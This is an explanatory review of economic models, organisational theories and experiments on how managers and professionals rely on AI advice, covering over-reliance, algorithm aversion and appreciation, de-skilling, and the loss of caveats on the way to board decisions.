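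Miller reports a less contrived case from Athey, in which a company trains an unbiased hiring system but leaves the decisions to managers who prefer people like themselves. The managers have a reason to read every application, so that they can argue for the candidates they favour. They work harder, but the hiring stays biased. If the company lets the system overrule them, hiring becomes less biased but the managers are less motivated.

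### When the advice comes before the work

In Athey and colleagues' model, the director chooses how much effort to make before she sees what the AI has found. In most offices, she sees the AI's ranking first and then decides whether to investigate further. She may sensibly decide not to, even when she is the better judge. If she would be right 95% of the time and the AI 90%, her own investigation would gain five good choices in a hundred. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that a rational person will accept the AI's advice if avoiding the effort is worth more to her than that gain.

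Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, ask when early advice makes the final decision worse. They don't count the effort spent on research, since a company can often see only the decision. They prove that advice never lowers the average quality of decisions when there are only two possibilities, such as "on time" and "late". Roughly, the director researches a foundry until she is sure enough, say 90%. If the advice makes her 80% sure, she continues until she reaches 90%, and if it makes her 95% sure, she stops there.

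The guarantee fails when there are three possibilities. In their example, a treatment helps one kind of patient a little, helps another a lot and harms a third. Advice can make a doctor confident enough to skip tests that they would otherwise have ordered and that would have improved the decision. Wherever such harmful advice exists, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that makes decisions first worse and then better, much like the dip in the table.

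The guarantee for two possibilities also depends on Chen and colleagues measuring the cost of research by how much uncertainty it removes. But a trip to a foundry takes two days however sure the director already is. Suppose she thinks both possibilities are equally likely, and a visit would settle the matter but cost her 30% of the value of a right choice. Without the AI, she goes and is always right. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, a visit would raise her chance of being right by only 20 percentage points, so she follows the AI without visiting and is right 80% of the time. She is better off because she avoids the trip, but the company gets a decision that is less likely to be right.

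*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to the AI, or hand it over and check the result. In the main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 to her and 14 to the company, and failure loses them 6 and 12. If doing the task takes 2 units of effort, she gets 2.5 by doing it and 3.1 by handing it over unchecked. A worker who is bad at checking therefore hands it over unchecked, and the company's payoff drops from 6.9 to 4.9. A worker who is good enough at checking to catch about 59% of the AI's errors raises the company's payoff to about 8.6.

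These changes can be abrupt. If the task takes the poor checker slightly less than 1.4 units of effort, she does all of it herself, and if it takes slightly more, she hands all of it over. That small difference between workers lowers the company's payoff from about 7.1 to 4.9. A company that looked only at its average worker could miss this.

### Recommendations as defaults

In all these models, the person follows the AI because doing so saves work or because the advice is informative. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, add a third reason: a recommendation works as a default, and departing from it can itself carry a penalty. A judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice may face an outcry if the defendant commits a crime. The same mistake would be easier to defend if the algorithm had recommended release.

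Suppose the company loses 1 if it turns away a good foundry and 3 if it signs a bad one. The director should then sign whenever the chance that the foundry is bad is below 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. The AI recommends rejection. After considering that advice along with everything else she knows, she puts the chance at 20%, so she should still sign. But if she signs against the advice and the foundry fails, she will suffer a further loss of 4 from an audit and difficult meetings. Her personal threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 3 + 4), or 12.5%, and she rejects the foundry.

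She over-relies on the AI here without deferring to it. She has weighed the case properly and knows that signing would be better for the company, so more training in judging AI advice would not help. The decision still doesn't use her private information. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this can make a recommendation worse than none. They also note that the pressure is usually stronger in one direction, because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. Ordinary loss aversion could have the same effect without any audit, if people take the recommended option as their reference point and feel losses from it more strongly than gains.

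The analysis also includes a cost that applies to every departure from the recommendation, whether or not it turns out badly. The text box for explaining why the director did not pick the recommended supplier imposes such a cost. If the cost is high enough, she will follow a recommendation she knows is wrong.

Their main remedy is to change when the AI gives advice. If people are afraid to go against a "reject" recommendation, the system should give it less often, and only in clearer cases than if it made the decision itself. It can also give a neutral answer, "don't know", in cases near the middle. Where people see a risk score instead of a recommendation, the system can withhold middling scores. This gives people less information, but it lets them use their own knowledge in the cases where the AI's advice is least useful.

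The argument assumes that silence is neutral, that the designer knows how strongly people feel pressure to follow the recommendation, and that the director and the company otherwise want the same thing. If she favors Foundry B because she likes its sales manager, some of that pressure may improve her choices.

A follow-up paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), tested several recommendation designs in an online experiment in which each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The best design was based on the assumption that advice would change people's minds only when they were unsure. People who used it did better than both people without advice and the best algorithm alone.

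### Shifting authority as the evidence changes

Most of these models settle the final say once. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a policy that adjusts it continually. The organisation keeps a reference process that it has validated independently of the AI, and acts on a weighted average of the two:

action = *w* × AI recommendation + (1 − *w*) × reference recommendation

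If the AI recommends ordering 1,000 castings, last year's planning method gives 800, and *w* is 0.25, the company orders 850. The policy adjusts *w* at each step. It uses Bayes' rule to update the organisation's beliefs about conditions that can't be observed directly, such as whether demand is stable or about to fall, and takes account of how reliable the AI has been. It then picks the value of *w* with the best expected results over time, after subtracting penalties for risk, for departing from the reference and for intervening.

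One penalty uses a measure Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk, which multiplies how uncertain the organisation is by how suddenly its beliefs have moved and by the loss it expects. Suppose a company has for some time put the chance of a slump at 10%, and a slump would cost 1 unit. Its Belief-at-Risk is then about 0.05. If the chance jumps to 30%, Belief-at-Risk rises to about 0.30, and the policy shifts weight away from the AI. Oddly, a company certain of a slump has a Belief-at-Risk of zero, because it is no longer uncertain. Dixon allows for other formulas.

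The AI's stated confidence has no effect on *w* unless something else changes with it. This rule is sensible because models' stated confidence matched their consistency poorly in Vardi and Sedoc's tests.

Dixon tested the policy on simulated investments. When a once-useful AI broke down, following it blindly lost 2.5% a year, while the reference process earned 5.3% and the policy earned 5.6%. With a perfect AI, following it blindly earned 8.9%, the reference process 4.7% and the policy 6.1%. The policy therefore gave almost complete protection against a failing AI, but missed two-thirds of the return that a perfect one could have added to the reference process.

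The policy also scored higher than five simpler rules in three of four simulated settings. In the fourth, where the AI was always poor, a rule that quickly fell back on the reference did slightly better. However, the score penalised many of the things the policy is built to avoid, which gave the policy an advantage. On return relative to risk, its average rank was no better than that of a rule based on the AI's stated confidence.

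If the reference is a formula, the real authority lies with whoever validated it and set the penalties. If it is the director's own judgment, her effort matters again. She has little reason to work hard on a recommendation that will count for 10% of the order, and her judgment may be poor by the time the company needs to fall back on it. Dixon does not model this possible loss of effort and judgment.

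### What the models leave out

In the basic version of Athey and colleagues' model, the AI either finds the right answer or reports that it has none, and the director can verify what it reports. So the model cannot represent opacity or a person who follows bad advice because it looks convincing, but it does describe a manager who stops putting in effort because the AI's advice is good.

These models also assume that people combine information correctly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that a person with an AI always does better than the AI alone if the person allows for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. If people ignore the overlap and count the same delivery records twice, the company does better with the AI alone once the AI passes a certain level of capability.

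The model also leaves out learning, since the director makes only one decision and her skills stay the same. If lack of practice doubled the cost of her effort in the worked example, the owner's payoff under human authority at *E* = 0.6 would fall from 0.81 to 0.705. An owner who gave the AI the final say for a few years might then gain little by returning it to the director.

The treatment of values is more troubling, because Athey and colleagues' model defines the owner's favourite project as the right one, and any disagreement lowers *α*. In the model, a director who wants to reward the local foundry for its loyalty is no different from one who wants more free lunches. The model doesn't allow for the possibility that she is right about what the company should value, so it gives no reason to let her make the final decision on that ground.

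Only McLaughlin and Spiess deal with blame, and they treat it as a distortion of decisions. But having to answer for a bad result is also a reason to investigate, and none of these models includes a way to weigh the two effects against each other. If a company punished failures equally whether or not the director had followed the AI, she would have no special reason to stick to its recommendation. But with the same penalty of 4, her threshold would be 12.5% for every foundry, and she would turn away many good ones unless somebody also held her accountable for doing so.

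## Theories of how managers lose the grounds for their own judgment

In the economic models, the director's skill stays the same, and she can find the facts she needs if she makes the effort. Organisation theorists have recently questioned both assumptions. In one theory, managers who let AI do their thinking gradually lose the ability to do it themselves. In another, even a very able manager may approve a bad decision because the documents that reached her no longer contained the facts that mattered.

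### Losing practical wisdom

Managers learn much of what they know by dealing with people and living with the results. Suppose the director once pushed a foundry so hard on price that it put her orders last when it was short of staff. She negotiates differently now, though she would struggle to write down a rule for how hard is too hard. Philosophers call this knowledge phronesis, or practical wisdom. It includes know-how, but also a sense of what matters in a situation and what would be right to do.

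In the *Academy of Management Review* in August 2026, Dirk Lindebaum, a management scholar at the University of Bath, and three colleagues published a theory of how generative AI affects practical wisdom. The university summarises the theory in *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026). The researchers use the term "epistemic de-skilling" for the gradual loss of knowledge-related abilities in people who hand too much of their thinking to AI, and they expect it mainly where managers are under intense time pressure.

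Suppose a foundry demands an 8% price rise mid-contract and wants an answer by five o'clock. Without AI, the director would phone the foundry's owner, ask the production manager how long the stock of castings will last, and perhaps argue with a colleague. Instead, she pastes the letter into a chatbot and sends the reply it drafts. The reply may be as good as her own would have been, but she hasn't learned that the owner is ill, that the production manager has doubts about the castings, or how such disputes go. She will have less to draw on next time, which makes the chatbot more tempting. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn*, points out that a company can measure the time saved, but the decline in judgment is much harder to see.

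Lindebaum and colleagues think the same tools can also strengthen judgment, which they call "epistemic up-skilling". A manager can use AI to challenge her assumptions and try out other scenarios. AI systems often explain their answers poorly, so a manager who has to justify a decision must work out the missing reasons herself. If the director has to tell the finance chief why she accepted the 8%, she will need to find out what has happened to the price of iron. The theory therefore predicts up-skilling mainly where managers know they will have to justify their decisions.

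This would not work if the company investigated only overrides that go badly, because the director would then be safest following the AI, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. She has to give her reasons for every important choice, including those where she agreed with the AI.

A harder problem is that the manager has to notice when the AI's explanation is inadequate. Chatbots can write fluent reasons for almost anything, and a manager who has already lost some of her practical wisdom is less likely to see what is missing. Accountability may therefore work better at preventing de-skilling than at reversing it. Nobody knows yet, because Lindebaum and colleagues proposed a model of how these processes might work but did not test it on managers.

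### How a caveat disappears

In *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, Hill (2026) describes a loss that can occur even if everyone's skills are intact.

Foundry A charges €300,000 a year for a dedicated production line plus €40 per casting. Foundry B charges only €55 per casting. A is therefore cheaper only if the company buys more than 20,000 castings a year. The sales forecast is 24,000, which would make A €60,000 a year cheaper. But 8,000 of those castings are for pumps sold to one water utility, whose contract comes up for renewal in the spring. If the utility leaves, the company will need only 16,000 castings, and A will cost €60,000 a year more than B.

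An analyst explains all this in a 40-page report, which then goes through three stages:

1. An AI system summarises the report: "Foundry A is cheaper above 20,000 castings a year. At forecast demand of 24,000 it saves €60,000 a year. The forecast assumes that existing customers stay."
2. The director writes a briefing for the finance chief: "At forecast demand, Foundry A saves €60,000 a year." She leaves out the assumption about customers because nearly every sales forecast makes it.
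3. The finance chief writes the board paper: "Analysis identifies Foundry A as the lowest-cost option, with forecast savings of €180,000 over three years."

The board approves A. One member has heard that the utility is talking to another pump maker, and she would have objected if she had seen the utility's name. If the chance of renewal is only 50%, the expected saving is zero. The analyst was careful, the AI summary was accurate, and the director and finance chief each cut what looked like a routine detail. Yet the company has signed a three-year contract for a saving it had no reason to expect, given what its own people knew.

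Hill calls this qualification attrition. As people and systems rework an analysis on its way to a decision, they lose, weaken or obscure things the conclusion depends on, such as assumptions, uncertainty, sources and dissent. This creates a formation–authorisation gap between the grounds that would justify a commitment and the grounds the person approving it can obtain, understand and challenge. The board could have asked for the 40-page report, but nothing it had seen gave it a reason to.

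Shortening the report did not cause the problem, since "Foundry A, if the water utility renews" keeps the caveat and is shorter than the sentence the board received. Opacity did not cause it either, because everyone could read the AI's summary and compare it with the report. Even with an opaque model, the gap can be small if the board receives the model's error record and known limits along with the forecast.

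Hill accepts that this attrition happened before AI. AI can add more intermediate versions, produced faster and looking more complete. If each stage preserves a particular caveat 80% of the time, the caveat has a 51% chance of surviving three stages and a 26% chance of surviving six. The 80% is invented, and a good AI summary might preserve more than a tired assistant's would. A board member could also ask a chatbot with access to the full report what the recommendation depends on. Whether AI makes attrition better or worse is therefore an open question, and Hill wants researchers to compare AI summaries with those written by people.

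### Hill's four tasks and four propositions

Hill divides the work of preventing such failures into four tasks, which different people can carry out:

- Boundary setting means deciding what AI may do, under which assumptions, and when to stop using it. The pump company might allow AI summaries but forbid anyone to treat one as a check on the original analysis.
- Interpretive challenge means testing how the problem has been framed. Asking the chatbot to criticise its own summary may achieve little, because it works from the same material. The salesperson who deals with the utility would be a better critic.
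- Reliance calibration means giving each contribution the weight its record on this kind of task supports. For the sales forecast, the company would check how well past forecasts handled contract renewals.
- Authorisation with answerability means that identifiable people approve the commitment, know its main reasons and uncertainties, can change or refuse it, and have to account for it afterwards.

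He then makes four propositions that researchers could test:

1. The more of these qualifications disappear between analysis and approval, the wider the gap, even if everyone does their own job well.
2. A wider gap raises the risk of acting on inadequate grounds, even if the task is no harder, the analysis is just as good and people rely on it just as sensibly at each stage.
3. When a situation is ambiguous, a challenge based on independent evidence preserves more qualifications than additional outputs based on the same premises, provided its points reach whoever approves the decision.
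4. Once a gap has opened, closing it while keeping a real power to intervene reduces accountability problems more than adding another human approval.

The first is nearly true by definition, because the gap consists largely of the missing qualifications. It could still fail if the people approving a decision had other ways to learn about them, as the board member with news of the utility nearly did. The second matters most. If boards with a wide gap make poor decisions only because the analysis was bad or someone trusted it too much, older ideas about accuracy and reliance already explain the problem. Hill accepts that his theory would then be only a useful synthesis.

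Hill suggests an experiment that gives two groups of executives the same recommendation, with the caveat about the utility in only one version. He also suggests following a recommendation through its drafts and asking those who approved it to name its main grounds and conditions. A company could do this with its last ten board papers. Hill reports no results from either test.

Hill recognises that keeping every caveat would make approval impossible, so someone has to judge which ones matter. The director left out the assumption about customers because it looked routine. A manager with more experience of lost contracts might have asked which customers it meant. De-skilling could therefore make attrition worse. But better documents would not restore a manager's skill, and good judgment would not help a board consider a fact it was never given.

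### Ways of knowing compete

A caveat may also disappear because the organisation doesn't regard its source as credible. Faraj, Leonardi and Sergeeva (2026), in *Beyond the tool view of AI*, propose viewing organisations as arenas in which "epistemic regimes" compete. An epistemic regime is a way of settling what counts as credible evidence, who may interpret it and how people should justify decisions. AI systems derive claims about what is likely or optimal from patterns in data, whereas professionals traditionally base theirs on experience, training and judgment of the particular situation.

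Suppose the pump company's forecasting model assumes that the utility will renew, but the salesperson reports that the utility's buyer has stopped returning his calls. If the company accepts only figures as evidence, it will treat the unanswered calls as gossip, and summarising them more carefully won't get them to the board. The director may have the right to override the forecast and good reasons to do so, but none that her colleagues recognise. Her epistemic authority would then be weaker, even though her abilities hadn't changed. A company can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a good forecast because the most senior person in the room has a hunch.

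*Beyond the tool view of AI* is an editorial that sets out a research agenda, so it does not show how often either of these things happens. The two sides in a contest may not deserve equal weight, and on a question like late deliveries, a company can compare their records.

*Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (2026), a position paper by Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, divides the knowledge that company decisions require into five kinds. Historical knowledge is what happened, such as Foundry A's past deliveries. Semantic knowledge is facts and definitions, such as what counts as a crack in a housing. Predictive knowledge is what will probably happen, procedural knowledge is how to do something, and normative knowledge is what the company permits or requires. Marx and colleagues think industry concentrates on historical and procedural knowledge and neglects the semantic and normative kinds.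 Company documents also seldom allow an AI system to trace why someone made a decision.

Marx and colleagues would give AI more control where it has the relevant knowledge, the task is routine, the goal is clear, the options are limited and mistakes are forgivable, as in checking the paint on car parts. Choosing the site of a new factory, by contrast, is a rare decision with many options, and a mistake is very costly. For this decision, they would have AI screen locations and challenge the managers' thinking, provided the company has written down its criteria in a form the AI can use.

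Their approach would help with the water utility, if someone recorded its renewal as a condition of the forecast, but less with the director's sense of how hard to push a foundry. Marx and colleagues warn of "uninvention", in which a company automates a process it doesn't fully understand and loses the human skill and knowledge behind it. They apply their framework to the two cases but do not test whether it improves decisions.

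### Measurements of skill loss

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. The AI was on some days and off on others. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The drop remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

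There are other possible explanations. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took in more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the doctors may have been hurried or tired. He also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the number of advanced growths found per examination did not fall, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Examinations with AI also found adenomas less often (25.3%) than unaided examinations had before AI was introduced. That difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent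 with a change in the patients or the workload.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through a total of 5,013 examinations, before they had AI, while they used it and after researchers took it away. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
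|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using it than before. The study was too small to be conclusive, since the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase.

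Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. That would suggest a lapse in attention more than a lost skill. But any effect might persist in a company's managers, because they will go on using AI, as the Polish doctors did.

Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes measuring a "skilling effect", the difference between how well people decide without an algorithm after using one repeatedly and how well they would have decided if they had never used it. Suppose the director's unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 74% over two years with AI, while that of similar managers without AI falls from 80% to 70% because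 volatile energy prices have made foundries harder to judge. Her skilling effect is then plus four points, although she would appear deskilled in a before-and-after comparison.

Randomised experiments provide such a comparison group, though for other kinds of work. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People performed better while they had AI, but afterwards they did worse without it and gave up more readily. Scientific American describes a trial in which 52 software engineers completed an unfamiliar coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, against 67% for the others. This is evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, not that it makes them lose one they have had for decades.

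The evidence on managers consists of what they and their colleagues report. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), which interviewed recruiters who use generative AI, is one of the closest studies. Some junior recruiters feared that they could no longer do parts of their job without AI, and one had not noticed that an AI system had changed the criteria for judging applicants. Others had used AI to learn new skills. Cristofaro (2026) asked 120 managers at small and medium-sized Italian firms how generative AI affects the knowledge behind their decisions, but did not measure their skills. In a survey by the consultancy BCG, almost 90% of leaders said they believed unchallenged AI output was a factor in declining capability, but the survey did not measure the decline.

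The experiments make de-skilling plausible, particularly for people who are still learning, but nobody has shown that experienced managers lose their judgment by using AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats even the Polish result as an early signal that needs confirmation.

### Skills that managers can give up

Managers have always relied on analysts, accountants and lawyers, and many could not do those people's jobs. A finance chief may no longer remember how to build the spreadsheet that supports her budget, but nobody thinks she has lost her authority. This objection changes little for Hill's theory, because reports lost caveats long before AI. It is a more serious challenge to the idea of de-skilling, because a large part of managing is handing some of the thinking to others.

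One possible difference is that many managers began by doing the work they now delegate. Suppose the director spent five years as an analyst comparing foundries before she had analysts of her own. If AI now makes those comparisons, her successor may never have done one. The coding experiment suggests this is a reasonable worry, but her successor could still be a good judge of foundries. *Can You Judge without Doing?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, observes that film critics judge camerawork without operating cameras, and wine critics rate wines they could not make. It offers a framework for working out when people need experience producing something to evaluate it.

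In the earlier example of 100 foundry choices, the director improved on the AI only through her private information, not her general ability to compare foundries. She could let that ability decline without harm as long as the AI kept working and she still heard news like that about the metallurgist, recognised when it mattered and knew what the company should value. But a manager who stops visiting foundries because the AI compares them so well may lose the private information she needs to improve on its choices.

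Her general skill is still useful if the AI fails. Suppose the AI is unusable one year in ten, and in that year she would be right in 80 of her 100 cases if she had stayed in practice but only 60 if she had not. Practice would add 20 good choices in that year, or an average of two a year. If she could stay in practice by working through ten cases a year without AI, at two days each, she would spend ten working days for each additional good choice. In the earlier example, examining all 100 cases took 50 days for each one. Nobody knows whether ten cases would be enough, but if they were, occasional practice could be worthwhile even when constant checking is not.

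Marx and colleagues similarly recommend "intentional inefficiency," in which systems sometimes hand tasks back to people even when the systems could do them alone. But doctors in the Polish study did nearly half of their examinations without AI after its introduction, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, unaided practice was not enough to prevent it, and managers might also need to explain and defend the choices they make in their practice cases.

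## Experiments on how far managers and professionals follow AI advice

In an experiment, researchers can ask questions with known answers and decide at random who gets AI advice, which companies can rarely do. This lets them see whether people follow the advice too often or not often enough. The two best-known findings seem to conflict. In one, people avoid an algorithm that performs better than they do, and in the other, they prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's.

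### Avoiding algorithms and preferring them

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies with 2,367 people in total. In the first, 361 people, typically in their early twenties, played business school admissions officers and predicted how well past students had done, using information such as test scores and interview ratings. The researchers had built a statistical model that predicted the same outcomes from the same data. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions along with the real results, some made 15 predictions themselves and saw how accurate they were, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus for the next ten students.

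The model predicted the real results clearly better than the participants did (a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.16). But people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not, and this was also true in the three other studies that varied what people saw. People who saw both the model's predictions and their own were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better.

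People seem to forgive their own mistakes more easily than a model's. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People's confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 among those who had seen no predictions and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could be due to chance, even though their errors were larger than the model's.

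Inflated expectations may be part of the reason. In another study, people ranked American states by number of air passengers. Those with no experience of the task expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed 6. Users with such high expectations can be disappointed by a model even when it is much better at the task than they are.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people move towards advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees the advice, and can then change the estimate. The result is the weight on advice:

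weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the procurement director thinks the company will need 20,000 castings, the forecast is 26,000, and she settles on 23,000. She has moved halfway to the forecast, so her weight on advice is 50%. It would be 0% if she ignored the forecast and 100% if she adopted it. People usually give another person's advice a weight of 30–35%, which would make her final estimate about 22,000.

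In their main experiments, Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same advice and changed only the label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, and the advice, 163 pounds, was almost exactly right. On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The gap was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and how much a stranger would like a possible date (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

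The findings are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst's participants in the first study also had to choose between the model and themselves. When Logg and colleagues repeated the air-passenger task without showing anyone the model's record, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. So part of the apparent dislike of algorithms is attachment to one's own judgment.

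People therefore seem to start with a high opinion of algorithms and lose it quickly when they see errors. A manager may trust a new forecasting tool too much in its first month and too little after its first bad quarter, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people that the advice was either one random person's guess or an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people's guesses. To be as accurate as possible, people should have given the single guess a weight of about 50% and the algorithm's estimate 100%. They gave the guess 24% and the estimate 34%, so they relied more on the algorithm but fell further short of the ideal weight for it.

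Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This may improve accuracy. But a director who can change a forecast of 24,000 castings by at most 200 has very little authority over it, even if she feels better about using it.

### Executives and other professionals

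Most of these participants were students or people recruited online. Logg and colleagues also compared 70 professionals in American national security with 301 online participants. The professionals gave less weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. When it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the online participants, and Logg and colleagues attribute this to the professionals ignoring the advice.

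That conclusion rests on three events, and the advice was badly wrong about one of them. It gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016, and one did on 29 December. The researchers scored forecasts by their squared error, so lower scores are better. The advice averaged 0.68 across the three events, while answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.50. The online participants may still have benefited from the advice, but this is weak evidence that professionals should listen to algorithms more.

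In *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, Keding and Meissner (2021) gave 150 senior executives a written scenario about investing in research and development, with advice from either an AI-based system or a person. The AI-based advice had more influence on the executives' choices, and they had a higher opinion of the resulting decision. They also trusted the AI adviser more and believed that using it made the process more structured.

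Keding and Meissner call this overreliance, but the investment was invented, so there was no outcome to show whether the executives would have chosen better without the AI. The experiment does show that mentioning AI can make a decision look better founded. The director's board might similarly be more impressed by "our AI system compared 140 foundries" than by the same comparison from an analyst.

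For *Research*, a 2025 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders asked nearly 300 managers and executives to predict the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Dataconomy's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025) reports that participants first made private forecasts for a month ahead and were then randomly split into two sets. One set discussed the question in small groups, while the other consulted ChatGPT and was not allowed to talk to colleagues.

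The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their original ones. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several reasons, including ChatGPT's dependence on past trends, the authority people gave it and its lack of emotional caution.

The finding about accuracy is weaker than the number of executives suggests, because they all forecast the price of the same share, Nvidia's. Suppose both groups began with an average forecast of $150, and ChatGPT users moved to $155 while the others moved to $148. If the price ended at $145, using ChatGPT would have made forecasts less accurate, but if it ended at $160, the same advice would have made them more accurate. The study would need forecasts for more companies, rather than more executives, to strengthen this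 finding. The change in optimism is more convincing because it does not depend on Nvidia's later share price.

The two groups also differed both in whether they used ChatGPT and in whether they talked with colleagues. Colleagues can pool several independent forecasts and question each other's reasons, so some of the difference in results may come from the ChatGPT users not being allowed to talk. A third group that used ChatGPT and then talked would have helped separate the two effects, particularly since Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend that combination. The article appeared in July 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones its executives could have used.

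Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, ran two other share-price experiments, in which participants could buy advice from an algorithm, financial experts or their peers. They were willing to pay most for the algorithm's advice and relied on it as heavily as on the experts', although its forecasts were no better than the other sources'. This matches the pattern in Logg's experiments, except that here participants' high opinion of the algorithm cost them money.

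### Better AI and less careful people

The economic models predicted that a better AI could make the person using it less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) with 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications. He gave some recruiters a more accurate AI system than he gave others.

The recruiters with the better AI assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. They spent less time on the applications and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. The recruiters with the worse AI put in more effort and got better at working with it. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference, which suggests that seniority may not protect against over-reliance.

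This effect must have a limit, because a recruiter who accepts every recommendation is exactly as accurate as the AI. Once the AI is more accurate than an attentive recruiter, an inattentive one who follows it will be too. The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about systems that are accurate enough for people to relax but too inaccurate to use alone.

A larger experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used harder tasks and a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-4. In May and June 2023, 758 of the firm's consultants took part, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. Those who participated fully earned a credit that affected their annual bonus, and the best 20% also received special recognition, so they had more reason to try than most participants in experiments. The researchers assigned 385 consultants to a task they expected GPT-4 to do well and 373 to one they expected it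 to get wrong.

The first task was to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch, in 18 steps ranging from brainstorming to writing a press release. According to results released in 2023, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster than those without it, and graders scored their work about 40% higher.

In the other task, the head of a clothing company wanted to know which of three brands to invest in to increase revenue. The consultants had a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders, and there was one correct answer. About 84% of those working without AI found it, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those who also received a short training in how to use it. Roughly one consultant in seven with GPT-4, or one in four with the training as well, therefore gave a wrong answer but would probably have been right without it.

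Graders also scored the recommendations for coherence, separately from correctness. Consultants who used GPT-4 scored higher on coherence even when their answer was wrong. A director is less likely to catch an error in a coherent memo than in a muddled one.

The experiment shows that capable professionals with good reason to try hard may not notice when they have moved from a task GPT-4 does well to one it does badly. Both tasks looked like ordinary consulting work. The experiment doesn't measure how often professionals over-rely on AI in general, because the researchers chose the second task to be hard for GPT-4.

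### What advice does to confidence

People who recognize that they don't know something can sometimes decline to answer. A director might tell the board that nobody can say yet whether the water utility will renew its contract. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested how access to AI advice affects whether people do this. In its experiments, people answered difficult questions and could say that they did not know. Some could also ask for AI advice, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

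*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 812 people answered questions about films. With AI advice, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. The advice also nearly doubled people's confidence. Paying them for accuracy reduced this effect but did not remove it.

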